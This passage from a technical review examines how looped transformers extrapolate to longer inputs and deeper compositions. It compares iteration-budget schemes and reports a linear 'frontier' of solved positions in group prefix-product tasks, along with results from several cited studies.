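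Parity has such a solution. Suppose the input is 1 1 0 1, followed by a marker where the answer will appear. The program copies the bits and sets the answer to 0. In each round, it shifts the copied bits one place to the right, then flips the answer if the bit now at the marker is 1.

| Round | Copied bits at positions 1 to 4 | Copied bit at the marker | Answer at the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 |
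| 1 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 |

After four rounds, every bit has passed the marker and the answer is correct. The marker collects the bits itself, starting with the last one. The program that motivates the scheme therefore takes as many rounds as the recurrence has steps, but it doesn't pass a running parity from left to right.

Copying uses the same shift without the flipping. For addition, each round adds the two numbers without carrying, records separately where carries arise, and shifts one result so that the carries line up with the next digit. Adding n-digit numbers takes n + 1 rounds.

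Each training example consists of an input, the correct output and the number of iterations T. The network runs for exactly T iterations and receives the original input again at each one. It produces the whole answer at once instead of one symbol at a time, and only the answer after the last iteration counts towards the error. Training begins with the shortest inputs and gradually adds longer ones.

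Fan and colleagues expected this training scheme to produce a reusable operation because the same block has to give the right answer after 11 iterations on an 11-bit string and after 12 on a 12-bit string. However, the scheme does not force the network to learn the program. A block that performs one round of the program per iteration would meet this requirement, but so would a block that solves the problem early and then holds the answer. The training runs for addition also used n iterations, one fewer than the program needs. T(n) is best understood as a number of iterations based on the program, which the network may use differently.

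*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* covers six tasks. The last column of the table gives a test length at which exact-match accuracy was close to 100%.

| Task | Iterations in training | Training lengths | Test length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a bit string | n | 1–20 | 40 |
| Copying a bit string | n | 1–19 | 35 |
| Listing the distinct symbols in a sequence | n | 1–19 | 35 |
| Binary addition | n | 1–19 | 30 |
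| Number of ones in a string, written in binary | n | 1–19 | 24 |
| Binary multiplication by a number of up to two digits | Product of the two lengths | 1–11 | 16 |

These inputs are about 1.3 to 2 times as long as the longest in training. The convolutional networks with recall extrapolated much further, from 32 bits to 512, but Fan and colleagues did not test their networks on inputs close to that length.

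The three main baselines generate the answer one symbol at a time, as language models do. The first is an untied stack 20 times as deep as the looped block. The second is the same stack with 20 filler symbols added before the answer, which give it more positions to compute with. The third loops the block 20 times on every input. All three did worse than the length-tied network on longer inputs, and the plain stack failed at addition and copying when the inputs were ten digits longer than in training.

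Those comparisons change both the form of the output and the number of iterations. A closer comparison uses a network that still produces its answer all at once but always runs the maximum number of iterations used in training. This network generally did worse than the one with a variable number of iterations. Removing recall also reduced accuracy, most visibly when adding numbers, counting ones and listing distinct symbols.

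### How reliable the length-tied scheme is

Fan and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, used the same design with 32 runs for addition and 18 for each of three other tasks. They trained on lengths below 20 and tested on lengths from 20 to 60. On addition with n iterations, some runs handled much longer numbers, while in others accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training lengths. Average accuracy was already below 90% at 25 digits, whereas Fan and colleagues reported nearly perfect results at 30. The variation between runs may explain part of this difference, though the two groups may also have trained their networks differently.

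Kuo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the number of iterations in training: always 20, always n, a random number within five of n, and a number drawn from a learned distribution. The table shows average accuracy on the longer inputs when each network stops by its own rule. The figures in brackets show how often the network had the right answer in at least one iteration up to n + 2, which can be measured only if the correct answer is known.

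| Iterations in training | Addition | Nested brackets | Distinct symbols | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.8% (34.2%) | 51.8% (84.6%) | 24.4% (66.1%) | 33.0% (62.3%) |
| n | 14.3% (22.1%) | 34.2% (66.6%) | 64.5% (78.5%) | 43.8% (68.7%) |
| Within 5 of n | 29.6% (30.9%) | 85.4% (88.2%) | 68.8% (73.2%) | 54.4% (55.9%) |
| Learned | 39.2% (45.0%) | 93.2% (97.5%) | 77.5% (82.8%) | 41.3% (43.2%) |

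Setting the number of training iterations to exactly n, the input length, did worse than always using 20 on two of the four tasks. Varying the number slightly around n raised accuracy on all four when the network's own rule determined when to stop. Kuo and colleagues attribute the exact schedule's weaker results to the perfect correlation between length and iterations in the training data. A network trained on 12-digit sums only at 12 iterations can learn a method that works at that iteration and no other. Randomly varying the number trains it to be correct at nearby iterations too.

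Randomizing the number of iterations mainly made the results more consistent. On addition, the standard deviation between runs fell from 9.9 percentage points with exactly n iterations to 5.9 with a random number within five of n. A range of ten on either side kept the standard deviation low but lowered typical accuracy again. On copying, the learned distribution gave the most consistent runs but the lowest bracketed accuracy, so consistent runs do not guarantee good extrapolation.

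In *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026) also let the network learn how long to run, separately for each digit of the answer. Their one-layer block adds decimal numbers written with the lowest digit first, so that carries move in the same direction as the network writes its answer. In each of three training ranges, accuracy stayed above 99% up to 1.8 times the training length. A version that always ran 40 iterations solved sums of the training length but did much worse on longer ones. The comparison includes only a single run of this fixed version, which is weak evidence given how much Kuo and colleagues' runs varied.

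### Choosing iterations without knowing the depth

Kohli and colleagues used the second scheme. Their networks run either for a fixed number of iterations on every question or for a number drawn at random for each training batch. Neither number depends on how many hops a question needs. The networks receive the input only at the start.

Kohli and colleagues tested two kinds of generalisation on the knowledge-graph task, in which a question names a starting entity and a list of relations to follow. The first test used only two-hop questions and measured whether the network could combine facts that it had never combined in training. They set aside 5% of the 40,000 facts, which the network learned only individually, and built its 273,600 two-hop training questions from the other 95%.

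The researchers call it systematic generalisation if the network can then answer two-hop questions built from the facts that were set aside. An ordinary four-layer transformer never learned to do this. A transformer that looped the same four layers twice learned to do it after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one that looped them four times learned after about 2,000.

The ability developed in three stages. Kohli and colleagues tracked them by using the logit lens to look for the entity that links the two hops, such as John Lennon in the question about the performer of *Imagine*.

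1. The network memorises its training questions within about a hundred passes. It gives the right final answers, but the linking entity is not reliably readable from its internal state.
2. Much later, it begins to answer new two-hop questions, as long as it has already used their facts in other two-hop questions. The linking entity now becomes readable, and the final answer follows at a greater effective depth. Researchers call this kind of delayed generalisation grokking.
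3. Only when accuracy on those questions is nearly perfect does the network start to combine the facts that were set aside, which it had never used in any two-hop question.

An untied eight-layer transformer, with the same effective depth as four layers looped twice, went through the first two stages but never reached the third. It could find the linking entity in unfamiliar questions, but only in its last layers, which left too few layers for the second hop. This supports the explanation that weight tying helps by making every stored fact available at every hop. The test did not involve extrapolation in length or depth, and the networks ran for the same number of iterations as in training.

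### Answering questions with more hops

The second test increases the number of hops. It uses a smaller graph with 200 entities and 10 relations, built so that the last few relations in a question are not enough to determine the answer. Training starts with single facts and two-hop questions. Once the network answers 95% of new two-hop questions correctly, three-hop questions join the training data, and so on until the network fails to reach the threshold.

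Kohli and colleagues compared training with a fixed number of iterations, from one to eight, and training with a random number between two and eight, averaging about four. More iterations in training generally let the network learn questions with more hops. It learned up to 13 hops with six iterations and up to 16 with seven or eight. Training with a random number of iterations reached the most hops, 19. The network trained this way needed over 1.3 million updates to master four hops but very few more to learn the rest, so the hard part was apparently finding the rule.

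When the networks ran for the same number of iterations as in training, none did well on questions deeper than those it had learned. When run for longer, the network trained with six iterations went from 13 hops to 17, and the one trained with eight went from 16 to 24. Networks trained with four or fewer iterations did not improve when run for longer.

The network trained with eight iterations was also trained on deeper questions, so these figures don't show how much each helped. Kohli and colleagues therefore trained several networks on the same questions of up to 12 hops and ran them for more iterations at test time.

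| Iterations in training | Deepest training questions | Deepest questions solved with extra iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 hops | 14 hops |
| 8 | 12 hops | 19 hops |
| Random, 2 to 8 | 12 hops | 19 hops |

With equal data, training with random numbers of iterations worked no better than training with a fixed eight, though it needed only about half as many iterations per update. The network trained with random numbers did better in the main experiment because it learned deeper questions during training. Going from 12 hops to 19 is a gain of more than half, comparable to the gains in length that Fan and colleagues found. Beyond about 15 iterations, this network stopped improving on deeper questions.

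Kohli and colleagues also trained untied stacks of 8, 16 and 24 layers. These learned fewer hops than looped networks of equal effective depth and did not extrapolate to deeper questions.

The starting weights also mattered. The successful networks started with a block that left its input unchanged, which keeps a long loop stable early in training. With ordinary random starting weights, five runs at five iterations behaved very differently from one another, and one was stable but gained nothing from extra iterations. Kohli and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a fixed number of iterations only twice and the one with a random number three times, so the exact hop counts are less certain than the general trend.

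Evidence is mixed on whether training with more iterations improves extrapolation. Kohli and colleagues drew the number of training iterations at random and raised the maximum from 8 to 12 and 16, but this did not consistently increase the ratio between the deepest questions solved and the deepest learned. Nor did using larger blocks. By contrast, *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) reports that accuracy on familiar kinds of input levelled off at about two training iterations, while accuracy on unfamiliar kinds kept improving up to about 36. The pattern was the same when the block received the iteration number as a signal. A researcher who chose the number of iterations by checking accuracy on familiar inputs would therefore see little reason to use more than two.

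### Earlier work on staying stable

Before either of these schemes, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) addressed a simpler requirement, that the answer should not get worse when the loop continues. In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, they trained a one-layer looped transformer to fit functions to data. Each input contains example pairs, such as 40 points and their values under an unknown linear function, followed by a new point whose value the network must predict. Such problems suit a loop because gradient descent, a standard method, solves them by repeatedly improving an estimate in small steps.

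Yang and colleagues averaged the error over iterations b − T to b, instead of scoring only the final iteration, b. Here T is the length of the window, not the number of iterations. With b = 20 and T = 15, the network has to predict well at every iteration from 5 to 20.

If b, the last trained iteration, was too small, the prediction deteriorated when the loop ran past it, but with a large enough b the prediction settled and stayed good. A short window T saved memory but hurt performance, and a long one could make training unstable. For linear functions, b = 20 was enough with T = 15 but not with T = 10. Other problems needed different values, such as b = 70 and T = 15 for decision trees, which predict by applying a series of tests to the input. Without recall, the prediction quickly deteriorated after iteration b.

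The looped network matched an ordinary 12-layer transformer on linear functions while using about a twelfth of the parameters. But it did worse than the transformer when the test points were three times as large as those in training. Yang and colleagues concluded that it had learned an algorithm that works only for data like its training data.

*LoopICL* (2026), a more recent paper on similar tasks that applies a looped block to tables of data, also reports that networks trained with a single fixed number of iterations perform worse when they run for longer. It suggests that later updates may gradually overwrite what the first iterations computed. Yang and colleagues' window, Bansal and colleagues' progressive loss and Kuo and colleagues' random variation all address this by scoring the network at several iterations.

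### What the user has to know

Fan and colleagues' training scheme requires the number of iterations to be specified for every training example. For parity, this number is easy to find by counting the bits. It is harder to find for a maze, because two images of the same size can have routes of very different lengths. At test time, the user can calculate the number the same way or choose it based on the network's confidence.

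Kohli and colleagues' scheme needs no such number in training, which they consider closer to realistic problems. The user must still choose one at test time, and the hop counts above come from trying a range of iterations, though Kohli and colleagues also tested an automatic stopping rule. Their task doesn't fully test the advantage they describe, because each question lists one relation per hop. The exact number of hops is therefore clear from the question's length, and a user could apply Fan and colleagues' rule to it.

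Liang and colleagues trained both designs on the same tasks and found that each handled chains longer than those in training, although the two store and pass on the running value differently. They caution that the designs also differ in recall, normalisation, masking, the position where the answer appears, and how training sets the number of iterations, so the results cannot show which method of handling the running value is better.

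### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

These experiments test different combinations of three abilities, though researchers often describe all the results as extrapolation. Compared with training, a network may handle a longer input, carry out a deeper composition (a longer chain of steps that each depend on the last), or run for more iterations without losing its answer.

| Experiment | Longer input | Deeper composition | More iterations than in training |
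|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, from 19 symbols to 35 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parity, from 20 bits to 40 | Yes | Depends on the method | Yes |
| Two-hop questions built from the facts set aside | No | No | No |
| Knowledge-graph questions, from 16 hops to 24 | Yes, by one symbol per hop | Yes | Yes |
| Fitting functions for longer than in training | No | No | Yes |

Copying tests only length, because each output symbol depends on a single input symbol and can be computed independently of the others. For parity, a serial method needs 20 more steps on the longer string, while a parallel scan needs only one more round. The knowledge-graph questions come closer to isolating depth, but they also get longer with each hop. A walk around a ring of fixed size, with the number of hops given in the input, separates depth from length better.

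A network can be stable without having the other two abilities. Yang and colleagues' networks kept a good answer on the same input for many extra iterations, but those iterations did not solve a larger problem.

The last column also depends on the range of iterations used in training. Le and colleagues point out that a network may improve with more iterations while staying within its training range, as can happen with the language model Huginn, which was trained with a random number of iterations. Similarly, Kohli and colleagues' random network was trained with up to eight iterations, so only its gains beyond eight show that it can use more iterations than it did in training.

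## How fast the solved part of a sequence grows

Zhang and colleagues recorded the answer at every position after every iteration in about 170 small looped transformers, because accuracy after the last iteration does not show what the earlier iterations did. The main task is to output the running product, or prefix product, of a sequence of group elements.

S4 is the group of reorderings of four objects, S5 is the group of reorderings of five, and A5 is a 60-element subset of S5. The fourth group is addition modulo 60.

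The smallest networks, which supply most of the results, loop a block of two transformer layers and have no positional embeddings. Training starts with inputs of up to four elements and moves on to 8, 16 and 32. The loss covers the answers at all positions but is usually computed only after the last iteration. The training budget T, the number of iterations allowed for an input of length n, is 2n, n, n/2 or n/4 in the main comparison. Other networks have a budget of about log₂ n + 3, which gives eight iterations for 32 elements.

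### When an answer settles

The main measurement is the convergence time τ(n, i). For an input of length n, it is the first iteration after which the network's answer at position i no longer changes:

τ(n, i) = the smallest k such that the answer at position i is the same after every iteration from k to the last.

Zhang and colleagues read the answers with the network's own output layer and measure τ only on inputs that the network solves. A position counts as converged only once its answer stays right, because it can be right by luck before then. In the parallel scan of 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 described earlier, position 6 holds the right bit after round one, the wrong bit after round two and the right bit after round three, so its convergence time is 3.

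The slowest position in an input determines τ_max(n), and the three kinds of method differ in how fast τ_max(n) grows with n. The table shows the expected values if a shortcut takes one iteration and a scan takes one iteration per round.

| Method | n = 8 | n = 32 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-depth shortcut | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parallel scan | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Serial, one position per iteration | 8 | 32 | 128 |
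| Serial, two positions per iteration | 4 | 16 | 64 |

To calibrate the measurement, Zhang and colleagues trained parity networks that do not receive bit i of the input until iteration i, so the networks cannot finish early. As expected, τ_max grew by 1.00 iteration per added bit.

This calibration confirms when answers settle, but not how the network computes them. A network that recounted all the visible 1s at every iteration would also settle position i at iteration i, without passing along a running value. The comparison with shortcuts is less clear. Parity networks with a fixed number of iterations should have given a flat reading if they used a shortcut, but their slopes were 0.39 to 0.41 over the narrow range of lengths they solved. The calibration also includes no network known to run a scan. A linear reading is therefore evidence that answers settle in sequence, but identifying the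 method requires other evidence.

### Why late iterations are uninformative

Researchers often study a loop by skipping an iteration to see whether the answer changes, or by comparing what the block does in successive iterations. Both methods can mislead when the loop has reached a fixed point.

Suppose that a network solves its input by iteration 10, after which its state stops changing, and that it runs until iteration 32. Skipping iteration 20 then makes no difference, and iterations 20 and 21 look identical because the same block is acting on the same state. Both observations would be the same whether the network took a shortcut in its first iteration or worked through the input one position at a time for ten iterations, so they cannot distinguish the two methods.

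Zhang and colleagues proved this for exact fixed points and gave a version for states that are still changing slightly. They also tested it on 64 networks trained on parity and on adding one to a binary number. All 64 were perfect on inputs like those in training, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. Among networks that differed only in random seed, which sets the starting weights, accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 10% to 95%.

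In the 50 networks that solved enough of the test inputs, skipping a single iteration never changed a correct answer. Measures of similarity between iterations correlated at most weakly with accuracy on longer inputs (at most 0.32 in absolute value), but measurements of the frontier on training-length inputs did predict which seeds would extrapolate.

Skipping iterations can still be informative if the experimenter tries every starting point for the skip. In networks with a moving frontier, skips were harmless only after the frontier had reached the end of the input.

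### A frontier that matches the training budget

On S4 and A5, every network that learned the task solved its input from left to right, even though attention lets the last position draw on the first element immediately. For a given network, the frontier advanced by a nearly constant number of positions per iteration, v, across input lengths.

The training budget largely determined the speed. A network that has n/2 iterations for n elements must gain two positions per iteration to finish in time. Zhang and colleagues call this required speed, n/T, the demand. For inputs of length n_train and a budget of T_train iterations, their rule is

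v ≈ n_train / T_train.

The table gives their results for S4. The last column shows the fraction of a 64-element input that the solved stretch covers after 2.5 times the scheduled number of iterations.

| Training budget | Demand | Measured speed (range) | Runs | Fraction of 64 elements covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 (0.51–0.52) | 4 | 55% |
| n | 1 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 2 | 98% |
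| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 (1.93–2.13) | 4 | 19% |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 (3.60–4.00) | 2 | 0% |

Across 23 networks at eight levels of demand, speed was nearly proportional to demand, scaling as demand to the power 0.98 ± 0.04. But the last column shows that a network can run at the required speed and still do poorly on longer inputs, because the frontier may stall or the network may lose positions it has already solved.

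As an example, take a network trained with n/2 iterations and give it 32 elements. After t iterations, it should have solved positions 1 to 2t:

| Iterations | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved positions | 1–2 | 1–10 | 1–20 | 1–28 | 1–32 |

Position 27 settles at iteration 14 because 13 iterations reach only position 26. In general, τ(n, i) is about i/v, rounded up. It depends on the position i and hardly at all on the input length n.

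Part of the rule follows from the training procedure. With a budget of n/2 iterations, a ten-element input gets only five, so the network must have the answer at position 10 by iteration 5. If each position can use only itself and earlier positions, the first ten positions of a longer input go through the same computation, as Zhou and colleagues point out for their own looped transformers. In a network that masters every training length, the solved part must therefore grow by at least two positions per iteration on average over those lengths.

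It is more surprising that the S4 networks took two iterations to solve each position. With a budget of 2n iterations, a network could solve one position per iteration and then hold its answers for the second half of the run. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have explained this, because they did not show that faster solutions were equally easy to learn.

### Where the speed departs from the demand

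On parity, the solved part grew by at least about 1 to 1.5 positions per iteration, however large the iteration budget. Combining bits is so simple that attention can apparently handle more than one at a time just as easily, so slower growth would have no benefit.

For A5, the speed has an upper limit. Measured speeds were 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90 for demands of 0.5, 1 and 2, but only about 2.5 for a demand of 4. The network has to learn the product of every pair of elements, and A5 has 3,600 ordered pairs, compared with 576 for S4. Zhang and colleagues attribute the cap to this harder operation. In their full rule, the speed therefore equals the demand between a lower and an upper limit that depend on the task. In one task, however, tight budgets eliminated the moving frontier instead of speeding it up.

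The logarithmic budget sets conflicting speed requirements for short and long inputs. Four elements get about five iterations, which requires solving 0.8 positions per iteration, while 32 elements get about eight, which requires 4. Small S4 networks settled at about 2 positions per iteration, too slow to finish the longest training inputs in time. Networks of the same size reached a speed of 4 when the budget was n/4 at every length, so capacity was not the obstacle. Larger blocks were not consistently better. The largest ran at 2.73 positions per iteration, but their solved stretch covered only 9% of a 64-element input, compared with 33% for the smallest.

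A constant speed may also be specific to this kind of task. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained looped transformers to follow eight links through a graph, scoring only the final answer. A network trained with six iterations advanced by different numbers of links in different iterations. One trained with eight iterations moved mostly one link per iteration on some walks and two on others. Training never required these networks to be correct on a shorter walk after fewer iterations, so it constrained the intermediate steps less.

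### Late positions and extra iterations

If a network runs out of iterations before the frontier reaches the end of the sequence, the early answers should be right and the late ones wrong. Running more iterations on the same input should fix the late answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the number of iterations at test time. The table shows the average percentage of positions that were correct.

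| Task and training budget | Length | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, logarithmic, small network | 32 | 38 | 69 | 95 | 97 | 91 | 85 | 78 |
| S4, logarithmic, small network | 64 | 21 | 37 | 52 | 63 | 66 | 60 | 55 |
| S4, logarithmic, large network | 32 | 38 | 79 | 96 | 86 | 74 | 69 | 64 |
| Addition modulo 60, logarithmic | 32 | 53 | 75 | 74 | 74 | 45 | 12 | 5 |
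| A5, retrained from n to logarithmic | 32 | 35 | 61 | 76 | 76 | 52 | 26 | 13 |
| S5, n iterations | 32 | 13 | 26 | 38 | 51 | 78 | 99 | – |
| S5, n iterations | 64 | – | 13 | 19 | 26 | 38 | 51 | 64 |

The first row shows most clearly how extra iterations help. Small S4 networks trained on 32 elements with about eight iterations got 69% of positions right after eight iterations and 97% after 16. The late positions went from almost always wrong to almost always right. The inputs were no longer than those in training, so the improvement came entirely from giving the solved part time to reach the end of the sequence.

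The S5 rows allow a more exact test. These networks solve one more position per iteration, so after 16 iterations they should have solved 16 of 64 positions. Random guesses at the rest are right one time in 120, so the expected accuracy is 25.6%, and the measured accuracy is 26%. The predictions for 8, 24 and 32 iterations are 13%, 38% and 50%, all within about one percentage point of the results. After 48 iterations, the prediction is 75%, but the networks reached only 64%. By then the solved part should extend past position 32, the longest training length, so it no longer grows reliably.

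The gains do not last in the networks trained or retrained on the logarithmic budget. The small S4 networks fell from 97% at 16 iterations to 78% at 48, the A5 networks from 76% to 13%, and the networks for addition modulo 60 from 75% to 5%. Extra iterations first let the frontier reach the end of the sequence, then make correct answers wrong. A rough stopping point is n/v iterations, where v is the frontier's speed.

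A generous iteration budget in training does not guarantee that a network will keep its answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more generous budgets make a network stable, but this cannot be confirmed from the S5 rows, because the 32-element test stops at 32 iterations, exactly the training budget. Zhou and colleagues trained networks with n iterations too, and some of these deteriorated quickly. When training scored only the last position, accuracy at that position on 32-symbol inputs fell from 100% after 32 iterations to 22% after 64.

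### Testing the frontier by changing the state

The order in which answers become readable could come from the output layer alone. To test whether this order reflects the underlying computation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position after one iteration, let the loop continue, and recorded which answers changed.

No earlier position was ever affected. This may be weak evidence about the method, because networks without positional embeddings usually prevent information, and therefore damage, from travelling to earlier positions. The later positions are more informative. Those that the frontier had already passed kept their answers, while those it had not yet reached became wrong. The boundary between the two groups moved at the speed that Zhang and colleagues had measured from the outputs.

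Nearly all the damage to other positions spread through the attention in the first of the block's two layers. At the altered position itself, an A5 network trained with n iterations almost always restored the correct answer, but the two S4 networks and the S5 network tested almost never did.

Damaging a state shows that later positions depend on it, but not that it carries the running value. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it does on random finite-state machines, using networks whose solved part grew by one position per iteration. They took two inputs that differed only in their first eight symbols and copied the state at position 8, after iteration 8, from one run into the other. If that state holds the running value, every later answer should be the one expected for the input the state came from. In each of ten networks, this happened for all 237 pairs whose two inputs called for different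 answers.

Zhou and colleagues read each answer at the iteration when the frontier reached it, because many answers faded afterwards. The convergence time τ would have missed this frontier, since it counts an answer only if it lasts until the end of the run. The first correct iteration and the convergence time can therefore be quite different for the same network.

### Moving a learned method to a new budget

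Learning A5 from scratch depended heavily on luck. With a budget of n iterations, 8 of 22 runs learned to chain the products and handled longer inputs. The other 14 never got past the second position.

Zhang and colleagues then took networks that had succeeded under one budget and continued training them under another. This is called a warm start.

| Group and change of budget | Successful runs | Speed before | Speed after |
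|---|---|---|---|
| A5, n to logarithmic | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| S4, n to logarithmic | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| S4, logarithmic to n | 4 of 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Every run could still solve the task, and its speed moved towards that of networks trained from scratch on the new budget. This supports the speed rule, because the budget changed the speed of networks that already had a working method. When the new budget was looser, the frontier slowed down, although its old speed would have satisfied that budget.

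Learning A5 still takes some luck even though every warm start succeeded, because each one begins from a network that has already succeeded. The transferred A5 networks also performed worse with extra iterations, as the fall from 76% to 13% shows.

### Why S5 is harder to learn than A5

The groups were chosen to test whether theoretical difficulty predicts what a looped transformer can learn. The theory involves two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ circuits have a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and may use gates that count. NC¹ circuits combine two values at a time, and their number of layers grows logarithmically with the input length.

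Prefix products over S5 and A5 are among the hardest problems in NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ differs from TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve, so they expect no constant-depth shortcut for these two groups, unlike S4 and addition modulo 60. A looped transformer can run for more iterations on longer inputs, but the S5 and A5 problems could still be harder to learn.

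S5 was much harder, and no network learned it under the standard training schedule. But A5 belongs to the same class, and the networks that learned A5 handled inputs twice as long as those in training, so the class cannot explain the difference between the two groups.

The difficulty with S5 began with inputs of just two elements, where the network only has to learn the product of a pair. Zhang and colleagues counted the training updates needed to reach 98% accuracy on pairs:

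| Group | Elements | Ordered pairs | Updates, small network | Updates, medium network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 24 | 576 | about 500 | – |
| Addition modulo 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| A5 | 60 | 3,600 | about 4,000 | – |
| S5 | 120 | 14,400 | not reached in 40,000 | 6,500 |

The medium network could learn the pairs in S5, but still failed when it had to learn pairs and longer chains together. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained it on pairs alone for 20,000 updates, then moved on to lengths 4, 8, 16 and 32. All ten runs learned the task, with a frontier speed of 1.0.

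The reported exact match in these runs is at least 92% at twice the training length. This is hard to reconcile with the detailed measurements, where the solved stretch covered only 56% of a 64-element input in the median of two runs. There is strong evidence that the new schedule makes S5 learnable, but the results are mixed on how far these networks extrapolate.

Most A5 runs failed, so Zhang and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that membership of the harder class adds no difficulty at these scales. A5 also took more updates than addition modulo 60, which has the same number of elements, but this may only be because A5's products are harder to learn. The experiments do show that the failure on S5 was a training problem that a different schedule could solve.

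### Forcing the network to work serially

If training favours a serial method anyway, presenting the input one element at a time might make that method easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues presented the input this way to calibrate τ, and their networks solved parity on strings four times as long as those in training.

It failed on every group task tested, including A5. Scoring the visible positions after each iteration did not help, even though it gives the network much more guidance.

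The cause is unclear. When the whole input is available, a network can use its early iterations to prepare positions the frontier has not yet reached, for example by combining neighbouring elements. Hiding the later elements prevents this, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the successful networks prepare positions this way. They also report these outcomes only as success or failure, without the number of runs. Ordinary training on A5 succeeds in 8 of 22 runs, so four failures in a row would happen by chance about one time in six.

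### Does weight tying favour the serial method?

Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers learn parallel scans on these tasks, and that weight tying causes networks to learn the serial frontier instead. They measured the frontier directly in their looped networks but took the claim about ordinary transformers from earlier work.

Liu and colleagues proved that a scan is possible and trained shallow untied transformers that solved such tasks, but they explicitly do not claim that their trained networks use the method in the proof. Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence that trained models use a scan. They trained language models, most of them already pretrained on text, on sequences of 100 reorderings. The number of positions with a readable answer grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as it would in a scan, and activation patching gave consistent results. Some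 models first computed whether the product was an even or odd reordering and then used a scan for the rest. None showed signs of working step by step.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, found a similar pattern in untied transformers trained on A5. They measured the longest input on which a network of a given depth stayed at least 95% accurate. The line they fitted to the best runs puts this length at about 55 elements for 12 layers and about 313 for 24. With a serial method that handled a fixed number of elements per layer, doubling the depth would only about double the length.

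These networks differ from the looped ones in depth as well as weight tying. Li and colleagues' main model has 12 layers for 100 elements, so a serial method would have to handle more than eight elements per layer, whereas many of the looped networks had one or two iterations for every element. The shortage of layers could therefore have led the untied networks towards a scan, even if tying had no effect.

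The logarithmic budget is a better test because it allows enough iterations for a scan that completes one round per iteration. The looped networks did not switch to a scan. Their frontier still advanced linearly, by about two positions per iteration, and they failed to finish. Zhang and colleagues also gave some networks learned positional embeddings, which would help a scan find the element a given distance back, but the linear frontier remained.

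Weight tying does not rule out a scan in principle. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a looped transformer can track any finite-state machine on an input of length n when its repeated part runs log₂ n times, rounded up. Their design repeats eight layers and adds nine more at the end. Le and colleagues describe a one-layer loop that combines n elements of any finite group in the same number of iterations, but its width must grow with log n. Neither result shows that the small two-layer blocks in these experiments could learn a scan, so the frontier's linear growth may be due to the size of the block as well as the weight tying.

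Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of weight tying by comparing networks with 12 layers in total, which used one shared set of parameters, 12 separate sets, or a number in between. In one version of the experiment, all networks had the same width. In the other, networks with more sets were narrower, so that the total number of parameters stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of correct positions on 64-element inputs, averaged over three runs.

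| Separate sets of parameters | 1 (tied) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 (untied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, same width | 21 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 26 |
| S4, same number of parameters | 21 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| A5, same width | 10 | 23 | 17 | 25 | 23 | 15 |
| A5, same number of parameters | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At equal width, the fully tied network did worst on both groups. It did better than the fully untied network only when the untied one was made narrower to save parameters. Width matters on these tasks because each position has to represent and combine dozens of group elements, so the narrower networks had a disadvantage unrelated to tying.

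All the accuracies are also low. The tied network's 10% on A5 is about six correct positions out of 64, and no configuration exceeded a third on either group. The table does not show which method any network used, so it cannot confirm that untying produces a scan.

Training settings can also change how looped and untied networks compare. Sesodia and colleagues tested both, at the same effective depth, on walks around a ring of nodes. With a learning rate of 0.001, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, the looped network succeeded in all five runs and the untied one in none. At 0.0003, the looped network again succeeded in all five runs and the untied one in four. A gap at a single learning rate may therefore reflect how easily each network trains at that setting.

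The evidence suggests that weight tying leads networks to learn the serial method, but it is incomplete. A more convincing test would be to train tied and untied networks of the same width and depth on lengths that both can solve, then use probes or patching to identify the method each one learned.

### Results on the 32-bit benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also trained small looped transformers on the 32-bit strings of the public prefix-sum data. They cut the strings at random to get shorter ones and tested with exact match. Four runs allowed n iterations.

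| Run | 32 bits | 64 bits | 128 bits | 256 bits | 512 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed 3 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 0% |

Two of the four networks therefore extrapolated to strings four times as long as those in training, and none solved any 256-bit strings. The other two were perfect at the training length, so accuracy there did not predict their failure. In a separate measurement in the same paper, networks of this kind averaged only 76% of bits correct on 32-bit strings after 32 iterations. That conflicts with the perfect scores in the table, and the paper does not explain the difference.

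Exact match also doesn't measure how far the solved part extended in the longest strings, because a network that solved only the first 200 bits of 256 would still score zero.

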